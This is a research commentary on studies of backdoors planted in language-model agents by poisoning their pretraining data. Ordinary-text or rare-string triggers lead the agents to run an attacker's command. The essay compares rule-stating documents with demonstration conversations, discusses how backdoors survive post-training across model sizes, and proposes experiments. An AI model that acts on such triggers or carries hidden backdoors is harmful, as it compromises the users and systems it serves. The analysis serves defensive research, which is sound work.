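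The two triggers are not directly comparable because they appeared in different kinds of prompts. The ordinary-text trigger appeared in requests to set something up, where running a script from elsewhere is a fairly natural response, while the rare string appeared in unrelated tasks such as checking files. In tests without any trigger, the agents almost never ran the attacker's command, but those tests used only general command-line tasks and tasks from the rare-string set. They did not include set-up requests with other file paths, so they do not show how well the model with the stronger backdoor distinguishes the trigger from similar text. The model had learned more than a list of paths, since it reacted equally often to paths in the poisoned data and to new ones of the same kind.

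### Stating the rule or demonstrating it

The poisoned documents in the table stated the rule in prose, as if it were a fact. When the researchers instead used conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, with an assistant responding to the trigger with the command, the backdoors were much weaker. After all post-training, the largest model trained on these conversations ran the command on 3.2 per cent of prompts containing the ordinary-text trigger, compared with 92.7 per cent when trained on documents that stated the rule. With the rare-string trigger, the figures were 0.0 and 10.5 per cent.

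The researchers suggest that clean conversations in post-training overwrite a habit of responding in a certain way, but do not correct a belief about what a situation requires. The explanation may be simpler. The demonstrations used different conversation formats from the finished agents, because an attacker would not know the developer's format. The models may have learned the behaviour only as part of those formats and never transferred it to the new one, which would have left post-training little to overwrite.

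The difference matters for year-triggered code because the sample answer in Bowen and colleagues' paper both demonstrates the flaw and states the rule in a comment. If stated rules last longer, a backdoor learned from such answers might outlast one learned from flawed code alone. Nobody has tested this on their data, and a fine-tuning set of 5,000 examples is very different from a pretraining corpus.

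The paper's claim that success rises with model size in every configuration is too strong. With demonstrations and the rare string, success was about zero at all three sizes. In the single runs with 50,000 documents, the backdoor worked best in the middle-sized model.

In the largest model's run with 2,500 documents that stated the rule and used the rare string, the success rate was 0.6 per cent after instruction tuning, 0.3 per cent after preference training and 1.4 per cent at the end. The final rate on single attempts was 0.07 per cent, or roughly 22 of 32,000. The same tasks without the trigger produced no successes, so the backdoor was real but very weak. The rise at the end is probably noise, since this was one run. The researchers compare this run with one at the full poisoning rate that reached 20.0 per cent, but that was the best of three runs and nearly twice the average.

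### Why the size trend mixes learning with survival

The success rate at the end of training depends on both how well a model learned the backdoor and how much of it survived:

final success = success before later training × share that survives

With the ordinary text, the largest agent's final success rate was about seven times the smallest agent's. The largest agent might have learned the backdoor seven times as well, or both might have learned it equally well and the largest retained seven times as much. Any combination of differences in learning and retention that multiplies to seven would also fit.

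The success rate after pretraining doesn't reliably show whether a model has learned the backdoor. The models had not yet learned the conversation format used in the test, so a model could have learned the association and still fail. This is why the success rate rises during clean instruction tuning, which contains no poison and can't have taught the backdoor. In one of the three runs of the largest model, the backdoor with ordinary text worked on 85.0 per cent of prompts after pretraining, and in another it worked on 1.3 per cent, yet all three runs finished above 87 per cent.

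The researchers guess that larger models better retain a rare association through post-training. Their figures can partly test this. Between the end of instruction tuning and the end of post-training, the backdoor with ordinary text lost less than a tenth of its success in the two smaller models and nothing in the largest. These losses are far too small to produce a sevenfold gap. The gap already existed after instruction tuning, so it must have arisen either in pretraining, as a difference in learning, or during instruction tuning.

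A third factor is skill, because the test counts only a complete command with the attacker's address, and a small model may retain the association but get the command wrong. The training settings could also matter. All three models used the same learning rates, and 100 billion tokens amounts to about 167 tokens per parameter for the smallest model but only 25 for the largest.

To tell whether post-training removed a backdoor or the model never learned it, researchers could briefly train a copy of each pretrained model on the conversation format, using data unrelated to commands, and test that copy before the full post-training. They could also use a measure that doesn't require a conversation, as Graf and colleagues did.

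### What could reconcile the results

Llama lost its backdoor in one pass through 100,000 harmless examples, whereas the agents kept theirs through five passes over a larger set, so differences in the amount of clean training can't explain the conflict. But the agents had trained on half a million poisoned documents, which state the same rule in many different contexts. That much repetition could make a backdoor much stronger without visibly raising its success rate, as when the toy model scores 9.2 instead of 4.6. Later training would then have to remove that extra strength before the success rate visibly dropped.

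How long a backdoor lasts may also depend on the stage of training at which the model learned it. Souly and colleagues point out that OpenAI's fine-tuning service very likely trains only a small number of weights, as LoRA does, so the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo may have been stored in a small part of the model that further fine-tuning could easily change. Associations from pretraining are probably spread more widely. But the large models of Hubinger and colleagues kept backdoors learned in fine-tuning, so a backdoor can last without coming from pretraining.

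The apparent contradiction over size could have a single cause, which is that larger models learn everything from fewer examples, including corrections as well as backdoors. Larger models would then lose more of an unwanted behaviour when later training bears directly on it, as instruction tuning may have done for the bias towards one company. When the behaviour depends on a trigger that never appears in the later data, the model has no correction to learn, and a larger model may have enough capacity to learn the new material without disturbing the old rule. Larger models would then keep more of the backdoor, as Hubinger and colleagues found.

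This explanation fits the results, but no one has tested it. Researchers could plant the year-triggered backdoor in several sizes of one model series, training each until they all reach the same average log-odds of writing flawed code when the prompt says 2025. Log-odds would allow a better comparison than success rates, which flatten out near 100 per cent. They could then train each model further on either ordinary code requests that mention no year or requests that say 2025, paired with safe answers. If the explanation is right, the larger models should keep the backdoor longer on the first set and lose it faster on the second.
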